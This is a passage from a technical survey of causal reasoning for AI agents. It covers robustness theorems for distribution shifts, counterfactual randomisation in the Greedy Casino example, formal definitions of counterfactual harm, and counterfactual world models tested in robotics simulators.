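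In discussing Pearl's hierarchy, Richens and Everitt call the set of optimal policies under shifts "L2-complete", meaning that it determines the answer to every level 2 question about the variables that matter to the utility. They claim nothing about level 3, and Theorem 3 shows that an agent can respond optimally to all of these shifts without level 3 knowledge.

The necessity half of the result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies to agents that are robust to local interventions on all the environment's variables, and Richens and Everitt expect that only part of the model could be recovered from an agent robust to fewer shifts. "Learned" means that the model can be computed from the agent's policies, whether or not the agent stores anything resembling a causal graph.

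### Agents that change their environment

Most reinforcement learning falls outside these theorems, because an agent's actions usually influence the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction. In one example from the workshop version, an agent controls a sprinkler and knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. It earns a reward if the grass is wet, minus a penalty for using the sprinkler. One can again work out the causal model from the optimal policies under shifts. Under some conditions, a single robust agent also provides enough information to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

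However, the workshop version assumes the outsider already knows how the variables directly affected by the decision respond to it. In the sprinkler example, the outsider must know in advance how the grass responds to the sprinkler and the rain, and learns only about the weather. The method also relies on optimal policies. An earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), leaves policies with some regret to future work.

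Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allows for regret and for policies that choose at random. The agent's actions change the state of the environment, which the agent sees exactly. Its tasks are to bet on the results of its own actions. For example, it might bet on whether an action will lead from state s to state s′ "at most" 30 times in 100 attempts or "more", and then make the attempts. If the true probability is 0.4, a competent agent bets on "more" for thresholds well below 40 and on "at most" for thresholds well above it, so its bets reveal the probability. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret over many such bets must have a policy that encodes approximately correct transition probabilities. The approximation improves as the regret falls and the number of attempts grows.

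Nayebi notes that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the transition probabilities are level 2 quantities, and the proof does not in general establish level 3 knowledge. The exception is a deterministic environment, where levels 2 and 3 coincide. In other environments, an agent can play every bet perfectly without knowing how the next state under one action pairs with the next state under another, because none of the bets depends on what a different action would have done in the same attempt. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

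### Reconciling the two arguments

The coin example seems to contradict the theorems because they differ in whether the coin counts as a variable. In the example, an agent with perfect level 2 knowledge does not know what to do after a shift, but under Theorem 3, level 2 knowledge is enough for any shift.

In Richens and Everitt's set-up, the utility has no noise of its own. To describe the lamp in this form, one has to list the coin as a variable, and the utility function then states how the switch and the coin together determine the lamp. An agent that knows this function already knows which machine it has and, as with a visible coin, that is level 2 knowledge. (Machine A falls outside Theorem 1, since the switch does nothing there and no shift can change the best policy.)

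One could instead leave out the coin and describe the lamp as a variable that lights with probability 1/2 at either setting of the switch. This does not omit a common cause, because the coin affects only the lamp. But the only way to express the swap of the coin is then as a new table of probabilities for the lamp, one for each setting. An agent that receives the whole table can read the best action from it, which is all that Theorem 3 guarantees. The agent in the example received only the 10% at X = 1 and had to work out the other probability. A causal Bayesian network without the coin does not specify how the two probabilities change together, whereas the coupling does, provided it still holds after the swap.

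Level 3 knowledge can matter when training has averaged away the noise that shifts, but level 2 is enough if the model includes that noise. Russian roulette is another example. P(Y_1=1|Y_0=0) looks like a level 3 quantity when the model contains only the game and death. Once the model includes luck as a variable, the same 1/6 is the chance that the loaded chamber comes up.

An agent may also be able to learn what it needs from varied training, without counterfactuals. Suppose that on some training days the coin landed on 1 in 60% of runs. On those days machine A would light the lamp in 60% of runs at both settings, while machine B would light it in 60% of runs at X = 0 and 40% at X = 1. With enough of these runs, the agent could tell the machines apart.

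*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops a planning method along these lines. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the agent cannot see the full state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. The paper represents distribution shifts as interventions on a causal model, and the agent keeps joint probabilities for the current state and the environment, or "domain", it might be in. Suppose the domain is the coin's bias and the agent knows how machine B behaves under each bias. If the lamp lights in 10% of runs at X = 1, the agent can infer that the coin now favours 1 and that X = 0 is the better choice. This agent reaches the same conclusion as the one with level 3 knowledge, but uses only level 2 probabilities.

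Level 3 knowledge therefore helps in a fairly narrow set of cases. Training must have averaged the relevant noise away without varying its distribution much, that distribution must then shift, and new trials must be costly. The agent must also have another source for the coupling, since experiments in a single environment do not generally reveal it. An engineer who knows enough about machine B to specify its coupling probably knows about the coin and could have included it in the model. The case for level 3 is stronger when the hidden noise is too complicated to list as variables, as with a patient's biology, but the coupling can be trusted for some other reason, such as knowing that a treatment harms nobody.

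### Which level each kind of shift calls for

| What changes | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution of an observed variable | The patients in a new city are older | Level 2: the effect of each action at each age |
| The distribution of noise that the model includes | The coin's bias, when the agent knows how the lamp behaves under each bias | Level 2, and evidence of the new bias |
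| The distribution of noise that training averaged away | The swapped coin | Level 3, if the coupling carries over; otherwise new trials |
| A mechanism | A loose wire in the lamp | A description of the new mechanism, or new trials |
| The goal | The agent must now keep the lamp dark | Level 2, unless the goal itself refers to counterfactuals |

Changes in observed variables are the best understood. Suppose a treatment cures 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones. In a trial with equal numbers of each, it cures 60%. In a city where 80% of patients are old, reweighting the same two figures gives an expected cure rate of 48%, provided each age group's cure rate is the same in both places. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) turns this reasoning into a general procedure. Given a selection diagram, the procedure determines, before any data are seen, whether experimental results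 from one population are enough to work out the effect in another, and which measurements must be combined. It uses only the do-calculus, so it requires only interventional (level 2) reasoning.

Level 2 information can help even when it does not determine the answer. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* uses data from other environments to put upper and lower bounds on the reward of each action in a new one. If one action's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the agent never needs to try the first action. This reduces the number of new trials, as the coupling does in the coin example. The method also has a regret guarantee as long as the bounds are valid.

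When a mechanism changes, an agent can't work out the new one from level 2 or level 3 knowledge of the old one. Causal knowledge still helps because the other mechanisms usually stay the same, so the agent has to relearn only one part of its model. Some changes of mechanism are also predictable. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) describes a world model with several causal graphs, each of which applies in a particular hidden state of the environment. The agent uses interventions to learn which state triggers which graph. The paper reports good generalisation to new contexts in synthetic tasks and a robot arm task. In effect, the method treats a change of mechanism as a change in a variable, which puts the change in the second row of the table.

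Some shifts do not fit the table. Richens and Everitt mention environments that gain or lose variables, and selection effects, where the cases that reach the agent are no longer a fair sample.

A change of goal leaves the environment as it was, so an agent that knows the effects of its actions can work out a new policy without new data. Theorem 3 covers this case because the same network works for every utility function of its variables. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a companion result to Theorem 1, showing that the policies of agents that can pursue many different goals must contain the environment's transition probabilities. Agents that look only one step ahead, however, need not learn these probabilities. All of this assumes that the goal concerns what actually happens. Harming no patient is a level 3 goal, so an agent with that goal needs the coupling even if the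 environment never changes.

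## Are there decisions for which interventional learning is not enough?

An agent with perfect level 2 knowledge of its actions can still miss the best policy, even in an environment that never changes. This can happen when hidden factors influence both what the agent is inclined to do and which action works best, or when the agent's goal compares the actual outcome with the one that another action would have produced.

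### The Greedy Casino

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the problem of hidden inclinations with an invented casino. Its slot machines stand in pairs, one blinking and one quiet. A gambler arrives at one machine and either stays (X = 1) or switches to its neighbour (X = 0). Half of all gamblers are drunk, and half of all gamblers arrive at a blinking machine. Blinking machines attract drunk gamblers and put off sober ones, although the gamblers are unaware of this.

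The owners know about these inclinations. Their machines use cameras to tell who is drunk, and set the chance of winning accordingly:

| Gambler | Machine on arrival | Inclination | Chance of winning by staying | Chance of winning by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Quiet | Stay | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Switch | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Quiet | Switch | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Stay | 20% | 40% |

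The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, the average of 10%, 10%, 20% and 20%. Those who always stay win 30% of the time, and so do those who always switch. Those who always do the opposite of their inclination win 45% of the time.

The law in the example requires the machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors run a randomised trial, paying gamblers to play a machine chosen at random. They record a 30% win rate for both actions and pass the casino, although its ordinary customers win half as often. Standard bandit algorithms have the same problem. Because staying and switching have the same average reward, more trials cannot reveal a better choice, and the algorithms earn 0.15 less per play than the contrary gambler.

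### The intention as evidence

The better policy has the form π(X|X'), where X' is the action the gambler intends and X is the one he or she takes. Finding the best such policy requires E[Y_x|X = x'], the average reward from action x among cases where the gambler would have chosen x'. Statisticians call this kind of quantity the effect of treatment on the treated.

This is a level 3 quantity because it refers to two values of X in the same case, the one that would have occurred naturally and the one set from outside. The calculation also begins with abduction. A gambler who intends to stay is either sober at a quiet machine or drunk at a blinking one. Switching wins 50% of the time in one situation and 40% in the other, so the average is 45%.

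However, the calculation does not use the coupling, because it pairs the outcome of one action with an intention and never with the outcome of the other action.

With only two actions, one can work out the answer without recording intentions. Half of all gamblers intend to switch, and the casino's records show that these gamblers win 15% of the time when they switch. The trial shows that switching wins 30% of the time overall. If q is the win rate from switching among gamblers who intend to stay, then 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, so q is 0.45. The records and the trial together are therefore enough to reveal what the casino is doing. With three or more actions, each such equation has at least two unknowns, so the method fails without further assumptions.

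Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy based on intentions is never worse than the best policy that ignores them, because an agent can always disregard its intention. The two policies do equally well if no hidden factor affects both the intention and the reward, since the intention then carries no information about which action will yield the most reward.

### Counterfactual randomisation

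An agent can learn the policy through a procedure called counterfactual randomisation:

1. Let the agent deliberate until it is about to act. It may change its mind several times, and only the final choice counts as its intention.
2. Stop the agent and record the intention.
3. Pick the actual action at random.
4. Carry out that action and record the reward.
5. After enough rounds, compute the average reward for each pair of intention and action. From then on, take the action with the highest average for the current intention.

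An ordinary randomised trial skips the second step and so discards the evidence. Bareinboim and colleagues also give a version that explores more efficiently by running a separate copy of a standard bandit algorithm for each intention. Its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √(T log T), so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. An algorithm that ignores intentions can keep losing an average of 0.5 per round, for example if an agent intends each of two actions half the time and earns a reward of 1 only by taking the one it did not intend.

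These gains are in the environment where the agent learned, and they may not survive every change to it. In the casino, the policy of going against the inclination is robust to changes in the hidden noise, but not to changes in the mechanism that turns this noise into an inclination. The policy wins 40% or 50% of the time in all four situations, so it keeps working for any mix of drunk and sober gamblers or of blinking and quiet machines. A fixed choice could win as little as 10% of the time. But if a gambler had the opposite tastes, so that blinking machines attracted them only when sober, going against the inclination would win only 15% of the time.

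### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Counterfactual randomisation draws samples directly from a level 3 distribution, which many researchers had thought impossible. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) works out which level 3 distributions are realizable, meaning that some series of physical steps produces samples from them.

Besides recording intentions, their experimenter can, in some systems, change the value of X that one mechanism receives and leave X itself alone. For example, auditors who suspect that the software behind a speed camera is harsher on red cars can recolour the cars in the footage. This changes the colour the software receives, but not how other drivers reacted to the real car, which may have affected its speed.

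The main limit is that each case can go through each mechanism only once. Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that determines whether a distribution is realizable, given a known causal graph and a list of feasible steps. If the experimenter can set every input of every mechanism separately, a distribution is realizable if and only if producing it never requires the same variable under two different conditions.

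The joint distribution of the intention and the outcome of the action taken, P(Y_x, X), passes this test because the intention forms once and the outcome occurs once. The joint distribution of the outcomes of two actions, P(Y_x, Y_x'), always fails because the outcome mechanism would have to run twice in the same case. Physical experiments of this kind therefore can't measure the coupling between the two outcomes.

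*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, by Min Woo Park and Sanghack Lee, adds realizable counterfactuals to the actions a bandit can choose. In its example, a physician reads a patient's report of their health and forms an assessment, an AI tool reads the same report and produces a score, and both affect the treatment outcome. The hospital could give the physician a report of the patient's current health and give the tool a report of the health expected after the patient takes up exercise. An ordinary intervention on the report can't do this, because it would change the report for both the physician and the tool.

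The combination stops being realizable if the physician bases the assessment partly on the tool's score. The tool would then have to score both the current report, for the assessment, and the expected report, for the other half of the action, but its mechanism runs only once per patient.

Extra actions also require more exploration, so Park and Lee derive rules based on the causal graph for discarding actions that duplicate others or can never do better than them. The rules always keep at least one optimal action. Their experiments are simulations with fully specified causal models, and their corrected regret figures replace those in an earlier publication. The results support using the method to search a larger set of actions efficiently, provided the graph is correct and the separate inputs exist. The experiments do not test whether the resulting policy performs well in a changed environment.

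Realizable data can also narrow down counterfactuals that are not themselves realizable. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) study this problem in general in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*. The casino is a simple example. Staying and switching each win 30% of the time, so an ordinary trial implies only that the choice of machine decides the result in 0% to 60% of plays. Among gamblers who intend to stay, staying wins 15% of the time and switching wins 45%, so the choice must decide the result in at least 30% of their plays. The same holds for those who intend to switch. Recording intentions therefore narrows the overall range to between 30% and 60%.

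### Is an intention just more context?

One can object that none of this goes beyond level 2. The agent records its intention before it acts, just as it might record the time of day. A bandit that observes something before each choice is a contextual bandit, which learns the average reward of each action in each context. If the model includes the intention as a variable X', separate from the action X, then the gambler needs E[Y|do(x), x'], an ordinary level 2 effect within the group of plays that share the intention x'.

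For the casino, this objection is mathematically correct. Bareinboim and colleagues add X' to the model as a separate variable and show that the level 2 effect in the enlarged model equals the level 3 quantity in the original one. Their algorithm, which keeps a separate copy for each intention, is effectively a contextual bandit. The objection also holds for the speed camera, since the auditors intervene on the footage and measure the result.

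Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) reply with a harder example. Each evening, a user of a social media platform chooses between desktop and mobile and hopes to stay within a time limit she set herself. The platform exploits her hidden preferences. She succeeds on 65% of evenings if she follows her inclination, 70% if she chooses at random, and 75% if she bases her choice on her recorded inclination. She succeeds on 80% if she notes her inclination, logs in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisements appear, and then uses both clues to choose her device for the evening.

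In simulations with 2,000 rounds, Raghavan and Bareinboim's algorithm for this last strategy had much lower regret than a contextual bandit that treated the inclination and the advertisements as plain context. They conclude that the best strategy is not simply a contextual bandit. They also prove that no other realizable strategy can beat this strategy in bandit problems with the same general structure.

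In the simulation, a learner wastes data if it ignores how the context arose, because the advertisements depend on the device the user happened to try. But one could also describe the evening as two decisions in a row, with the inclination recorded before the first and the advertisements observed between them. All the probabilities in that description are at level 2. More generally, anyone who can physically set the inputs of two mechanisms separately can treat those inputs as separate variables, and the experiment is then an ordinary intervention on them.

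Level 3 reasoning still helps people find useful variables and combine data, although the finished policy needs only level 2 knowledge of those variables. A designer who thinks only about E[Y|do(x)] has no reason to record intentions, and the casino's inspectors did not record them. The level 3 notation makes this omission visible and shows that records of people following their inclinations can already be used to estimate E[Y_x|X = x], which a generic contextual bandit would have to learn from scratch.

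### Do AI agents have such inclinations?

Bareinboim and colleagues cite evidence for hidden inclinations from research on people, who are often unaware of what drives their choices. Schulte and Poupart point out that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, has access to whatever its actions depend on. If the part of the system that makes the final choice has the same access, the intended action adds no information.

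The method can help when a hidden factor influences whoever forms the intention but is not observed by whoever revises it. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an automated system for restocking a shop, which can either replace the manager or use the manager's intended order as a clue. The order may reflect things that the system has no data on, such as changes in customer demand, and a fully autonomous system would discard that information. In their numerical version, the expected reward per period is 0.9 if the system does the opposite of what the manager intends and 0.1 if it does the same.

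A similar gap could exist between two programs. If a small controller approved or overrode a large model's proposals without access to all of the model's inputs, the proposals would carry information that the controller lacked. But engineers can often log those inputs, which would be at least as informative as the proposals. Nobody can log people's reasons, so the strongest case for counterfactual policies is a system that works with people.

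### Goals that refer to what would have happened

In the other kind of decision, which involves no hidden inclination, the agent's goal is itself at level 3. The agent may therefore be unable to determine how well it is doing, even with complete knowledge of each action's effects.

Some goals of this type are testable. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe a college with two models that read the same applications, one for admission and one for financial aid. The college wants any applicant who passes the admission screening but is refused aid to be someone who would also have been refused aid if they had been of another race. To measure this, the college needs the admission decision under one race and the aid decision under another, for the same applicant. Different models make the two decisions, so the college can sample them together by putting a different name on each model's copy of the application.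 This assumes that the name is the only sign of race.

Of 1,000 simulated classifiers trained with penalties based on level 2 measures of fairness, nearly half still exceeded a 5% limit on the level 3 measure. Classifiers trained directly on the level 3 measure nearly always stayed within the limit.

Harm is a more difficult goal because it compares two outcomes of the same mechanism. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from an account that is common in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. They define the harm of action a, in context x and with outcome y, as

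h(a, x, y) = Σ_y\* P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here U is the person's utility, and ā is a default action, such as giving no treatment. The formula counts only the outcomes y\* that the default might have had in this case and that would have been better than what happened. Benefit is defined the same way, but counts only outcomes that would have been worse. An action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default.

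Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, while half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have lived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

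A trial could not distinguish between the two treatments. As with the clinic's drug, it would show only that the expected harm of either treatment could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Recording one more thing before acting solves the casino example, but here it would help only if it revealed which patients would have survived.

Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, though one can question whether they should. Before treatment, each patient has an 80% chance of survival with either treatment, so a patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer one. The case for treatment 1 depends on the view that it matters whether a death is due to the doctor or the disease. People who reject that view can leave the coupling out of their decision.

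### The theorem about changed environments

Richens and colleagues make an agent avoid harm by subtracting the harm, multiplied by a weight called harm aversion, from the utility. Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. Suppose Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, and an assistant finds a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variance will never choose this trade. It will instead resize or cancel her investment, depending on the size of the penalty, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never reduces her expected return.

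The central theorem concerns what Richens and colleagues call factual objectives, which score only the context, the action and the actual outcome. Ordinary reward functions, including those learned from human feedback, are factual objectives. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and causes less expected harm. They prove that for every factual objective there is some distribution shift after which a policy optimal for that objective takes strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains in the new environment. The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default, and a person whose utility depends to some degree on the outcome.

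In the two-treatment example, a designer could teach an agent to prefer treatment 1 by giving deaths under treatment 2 a lower score. Suppose the mechanisms then swap, so that treatment 1 cures 80% and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and kills nobody. Both survival rates are still 80%, so the agent's scores don't change and it still chooses treatment 1, which is now the harmful one.

The theorem places a real limit on factual objectives, but it guarantees only that a bad shift exists for each objective and does not estimate how likely one is. It also concerns objectives rather than learning. Richens and colleagues show that the harm-penalised objective never recommends strictly harmful actions in any environment, but computing it requires that environment's structural causal model. Swapping the treatments changes no survival rate, so a harm-averse agent retrained on trial results would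 not detect the swap either. Someone would have to tell it about the new mechanisms. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using upper bounds on the harm.

The theorem does not contradict Richens and Everitt's result that level 2 knowledge is enough for robust decisions, because that result assumes that utility depends only on what actually happens. For example, an agent that aims to maximise survival loses no utility when the treatments are swapped.

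### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues apply their definition of harm to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A patient is harmed if they do worse on the drug than they would have done on a dose of zero. To predict how much a daily dose reduces symptom severity, they use a statistical model fitted to a meta-analysis of randomised trials.

The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. With a harm aversion of 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A lower dose can cut expected harm by half while reducing the average effect by only 0.2%, or cut harm by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%.

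They also test a risk-averse objective, which penalises variance in outcomes. An agent with this objective also selects less harmful doses at first. They then change the environment so that outcomes vary widely among untreated patients and less at higher doses. After this shift, the risk-averse agent chooses a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the one with the greatest average effect, however small its aversion to risk.

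These results are calculations from a model, and no patient received a dose because of them. The figures for harm also depend on how the model pairs each patient's outcomes at different doses. It assumes that a patient's random terms stay the same at every dose, so most of the variation between patients cancels out when it compares two doses. Trials cannot test this assumption, and a different pairing could change both the estimated harm and the best dose.

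### Disputes over the definition

Philosophers had raised objections to the underlying account of harm before Richens and colleagues formalised it. One objection is that it counts harmless omissions as harms. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had given them to him, but she has not harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that not giving Bob the clubs is the default action, so the harm is zero. If Alice were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and withholding them would count as harm.

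Another objection is that the simple definition finds no harm if Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have, because Bob would have lost his clubs anyway. For such cases, Richens and colleagues add a version of the definition that follows only some causal paths. This version compares what happened with what would have happened if Alice had not robbed Bob but Eve had still left him alone, as she actually did. Bob would then have kept his clubs, so by this version Alice harmed him.

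These replies give sensible answers by leaving important choices to the user, who must decide what the default is and which causal paths count. The causal model does not determine either choice. In one further case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Many people would say that Alice harms Bob only in the first case, yet the two cases have equivalent causal models. An agent that had learned the coupling perfectly would therefore still need ethical guidance to measure harm.

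Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a rival causal definition of harm in 2022. In its simplest form, an action is harmful if it leaves a person below a default level of utility and another available action would have led to a better result. Richens and colleagues object that this definition sometimes finds harm in harmless actions, is too hard to compute for anything but simple models, and cannot handle a continuous range of doses. The objection about computation gives machine learning researchers a practical reason to prefer Richens and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't show which definition better captures what harm is.

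## Can an agent learn counterfactuals from its own experience?

An agent sees only one outcome of each event. If a boat heads north through a hidden current, its log does not show where the same current would have taken it if it had headed east, however many trips it makes. The causal hierarchy theorem describes this gap. An agent that learns from ordinary experience can therefore answer level 3 questions only with an assumption about which outcomes of different actions would occur under the same conditions.

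### Why a better world model does not help

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that the problem remains even for a world model with unlimited data and capacity. Its simplest example resembles the two machines with the switch and the lamp. A hidden disturbance U is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and action a produces the outcome U. Action a′ produces U in one possible world and 1 − U in another. The two worlds match in every experiment, but if a has just produced 0.9, a′ would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

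A generative world model may seem to avoid this because it contains its own noise. It draws a random number n and converts it, together with the state and the action, into an outcome. If the conversion is invertible, one can recover n from an observed outcome and feed it back in with a different action, which looks like abduction, action and prediction.

Training constrains only the distribution of outcomes for each action. Suppose n comes from a bell curve centred on 0. Under action a the outcome is n, and under a′ the outcomes follow the same bell curve centred on 2. A model that computes 2 + n for a′ fits the data perfectly, and so does one that computes 2 − n, because the curve is symmetric. If a gave 1, the first model predicts that a′ would have given 3, and the second predicts 1. Which model a developer gets depends on the network's design and on randomness in training.

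*Counterfactual World Models* calls this "gauge freedom", a physics term for a change of description that alters no observable prediction. Relabelling the noise in the same way for every action leaves the counterfactuals unchanged because the change cancels out, but relabelling it differently for different actions changes only the counterfactuals. The same is true of diffusion models and other generators without an exact inverse. Only deterministic environments avoid the problem, because they have no noise to relabel.

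### Assumptions that supply the coupling

The simplest assumption is additive noise, where a disturbance shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the agent does, as in Y = 2X + U. The agent takes the difference between what happened and the average outcome of its action, and adds it to the average outcome of the alternative. It does not have to identify the disturbance, because two different currents that push the boat equally far lead to the same answer. The assumption fails when a disturbance changes how strongly the action works. For example, a worn motor that delivers 80% of every command reduces a large command by more than a small one.

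Monotone mechanisms allow the size of the shift to vary. The outcome must be a single number that rises with a single hidden factor under every action, so each case keeps its rank when the action changes. Suppose the driver's one-hour trip on Sepulveda Boulevard was slower than 90% of trips on that road. Then the same trip by freeway would have been slower than 90% of freeway trips. That inference is reasonable if heavy traffic all over the city caused the delay, but not if an accident on Sepulveda did.

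With a binary outcome such as survival, monotonicity is the assumption that a treatment never harms anyone (or never helps anyone). A trial refutes the claim that the treatment never harms anyone if survival falls, but a rise in survival does not confirm it, since the treatment might save many patients and kill a few.

Invertibility alone is too weak, because 2 + n and 2 − n are both invertible. In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, Chen and Du (2025) work out what else is needed when there are several variables. One class of models they study puts the variables in causal order and makes each one a monotone function of its own noise, given the variables before it. They prove that suitable assumptions of this kind fix the answers to all level 3 questions, even when the noise can't be fully recovered. The ordering is easy to defend for a treatment, a symptom and a later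 outcome, but harder to defend for the two coordinates of a boat's position, because neither causes the other.

#### Gumbel-max mechanisms

Many outcomes are categories with no natural order, so they can't be ranked or subtracted. Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed Gumbel-max mechanisms for these outcomes in 2019. Each possible outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score occurs, which gives every outcome the right probability. To compute a counterfactual, one infers which random numbers could have produced the observed outcome and reuses them with the probabilities for the alternative action.

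The appeal of this mechanism is a property called counterfactual stability. The outcome can change from i to j only if the new action makes j more likely relative to i. Suppose a robot can use grip A or grip B, with these results:

| | Object held | Object slips | Object drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip A | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Grip B | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The robot used grip A and held the object. Stability rules out that it would have dropped the object with grip B, because grip B makes drops less likely relative to holding. A formula in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) then gives an 87% chance that grip B would also have held the object and a 13% chance that the object would have slipped.

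But another stable mechanism fits the same table. In it, grip B holds the object whenever grip A does, and switching grips only turns some drops into slips. The answer is then 100%. If the two grips' outcomes were independent, it would be 50%. Nothing the robot can record about its grips would favour one answer over the others.

Lorberbom and colleagues accept that the choice of mechanism is free and train the mechanism to suit a purpose, such as estimating the average difference between two treatments with as little random error as possible. This is harmless when the target is an average, because every mechanism consistent with the level 2 data gives the same average, though some need fewer samples to estimate it. But a mechanism's suitability for that purpose is no reason to believe what it implies about one particular grip. The method also assumes that outcomes are discrete and that no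 hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

#### Paired data from a simulator

A simulator can supply the missing pairs by replaying the same disturbance with a different action. A learner trained on these pairs does not need to assume that the noise is additive or monotone.

The assumption instead becomes part of the simulator. An engineer could write one program that uses U and another that uses 1 − U, and both would match every experiment on the real system. Paired data are therefore only as good as the engineer's account of how disturbances work, and a realistic spread of outcomes doesn't show that the account is right. Outside simulation, the closest equivalent to paired data comes from two attempts in quick succession under a lasting disturbance, such as a bent wheel.

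### Adding a predicted difference to the observed outcome

*Counterfactual World Models* tries to justify additive noise from physics. It works with joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which are world models that turn each camera image into a list of numbers, called features, and predict the next features instead of the next image. If μ(z, a) is the model's average prediction for action a in state z, its estimate of what a′ would have led to is

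observed outcome + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

Suppose the model predicts that a boat will end up 4 metres east of its starting point on heading a, and 1 metre east on heading a′. The boat takes heading a and ends up 5.5 metres east. The estimate for a′ is 5.5 + 1 − 4 = 2.5 metres. An ordinary world model would still give 1 metre, because it averages over all the currents the boat might have met. The rule keeps the extra 1.5 metres that this current contributed. It requires only two predictions from an existing model, with no paired data or retraining.

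The estimate is exact if switching from a to a′ makes the same difference under every disturbance. Otherwise its average squared error equals the variance of that difference. The paper divides this error by the variance of the outcome under a′ to get an "interaction ratio". A ratio of 0 means the estimate is exact. The estimate is more accurate than the best prediction that ignores the observed outcome if the ratio is below 1, and less accurate if it is above 1. In the example with U and 1 − U, the ratio is 4.

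#### The error bound

The ratio should be small when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. The engine and the current each begin to move the boat straight away. The current can change the effect of the heading only indirectly, because a boat on a different heading soon reaches slightly different water. For a time step of length h, the paper writes the outcome as

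z + h·v(z, a) + h·w(z, ε) + R

where v is the push from the action, w is the push from the disturbance ε, and R is everything else, including the interaction between them. The typical (root-mean-square) size of R is at most Ch² for some constant C. When one outcome is subtracted from the other, w cancels, which leaves a typical error of at most 2Ch².

All errors shrink over short steps because nothing has time to move far, so it is more useful to measure the error relative to the spread in outcomes that the disturbance causes. If different disturbances lead to measurably different outcomes, that spread is proportional to the time step h. The squared error as a share of the variance therefore falls in proportion to h², so halving the time step cuts it to about a quarter. The paper also proves that no method with the same information has a better worst-case rate.

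The bound gives the rate at which the error falls, but not whether a given time step is short enough, because C depends on the system. An agent can't determine this from ordinary experience alone either. It can detect some bad cases, for example when its outcomes vary more under large commands than under small ones, but to confirm a good case it needs a simulator, repeated attempts under a lasting disturbance, or knowledge of where the disturbance enters.

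The log must also be free of confounding, which a skipper who felt the current and steered against it would introduce.

#### Contacts and faulty motors

The rule fails at any time step if the disturbance scales the command. Suppose a motor delivers the full command on average, but only half of it once, so the agent commands 4 metres and moves 2. For a command of 1 metre, the rule gives 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, or one metre backwards, but the agent would actually have moved half a metre forwards. The ordinary prediction of 1 metre is closer.

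Experiments on a simulated robot hand show the same pattern. The researchers gradually changed a fault from a constant offset to a pure scaling of the command, and fitted a new model for each version. As the fault changed, the interaction ratio rose from near 0 to about 2. With the pure scaling fault, the rule explained at most 11% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, compared with 41–42% for the same model without the correction.

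Contact between objects causes errors because a small disturbance can determine whether they touch. In a task where a robot pushes a block, the rule predicted the block's velocity less accurately than a method that ignored the outcome. Both used exact averages from the simulator, so more training would not fix the problem.

The choice of measurements also matters. For an underwater vehicle, the sine of the pitch angle behaved additively, but the cosine did not. Raw pixels fail badly, since adding the difference between two average images to a picture of a boat leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy instead of moving the boat.

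#### What the experiments found

The tests used seven simulators with rendered images and hidden disturbances such as a miscalibrated servo. The models trained only on ordinary transitions, with about 8,000 episodes per simulator in the main comparison. To produce the true answers for testing, each simulator replayed the same state and disturbance with different actions. The score is R², the share of the variation in those answers that the predictions explain.

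On four simulators (a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a task of carrying liquid), the correction raised R² from 38–46% to 86–96%. An oracle given the true simulator and its full state, but not the disturbance, scored 49–51%. Copying the observed outcome scored 7–44%, and applying the correction with an outcome from a different event scored 6% or less. The gain therefore came from information about the particular event. For an underwater vehicle, the correction needed 16 times as much data to reach 90–94%.

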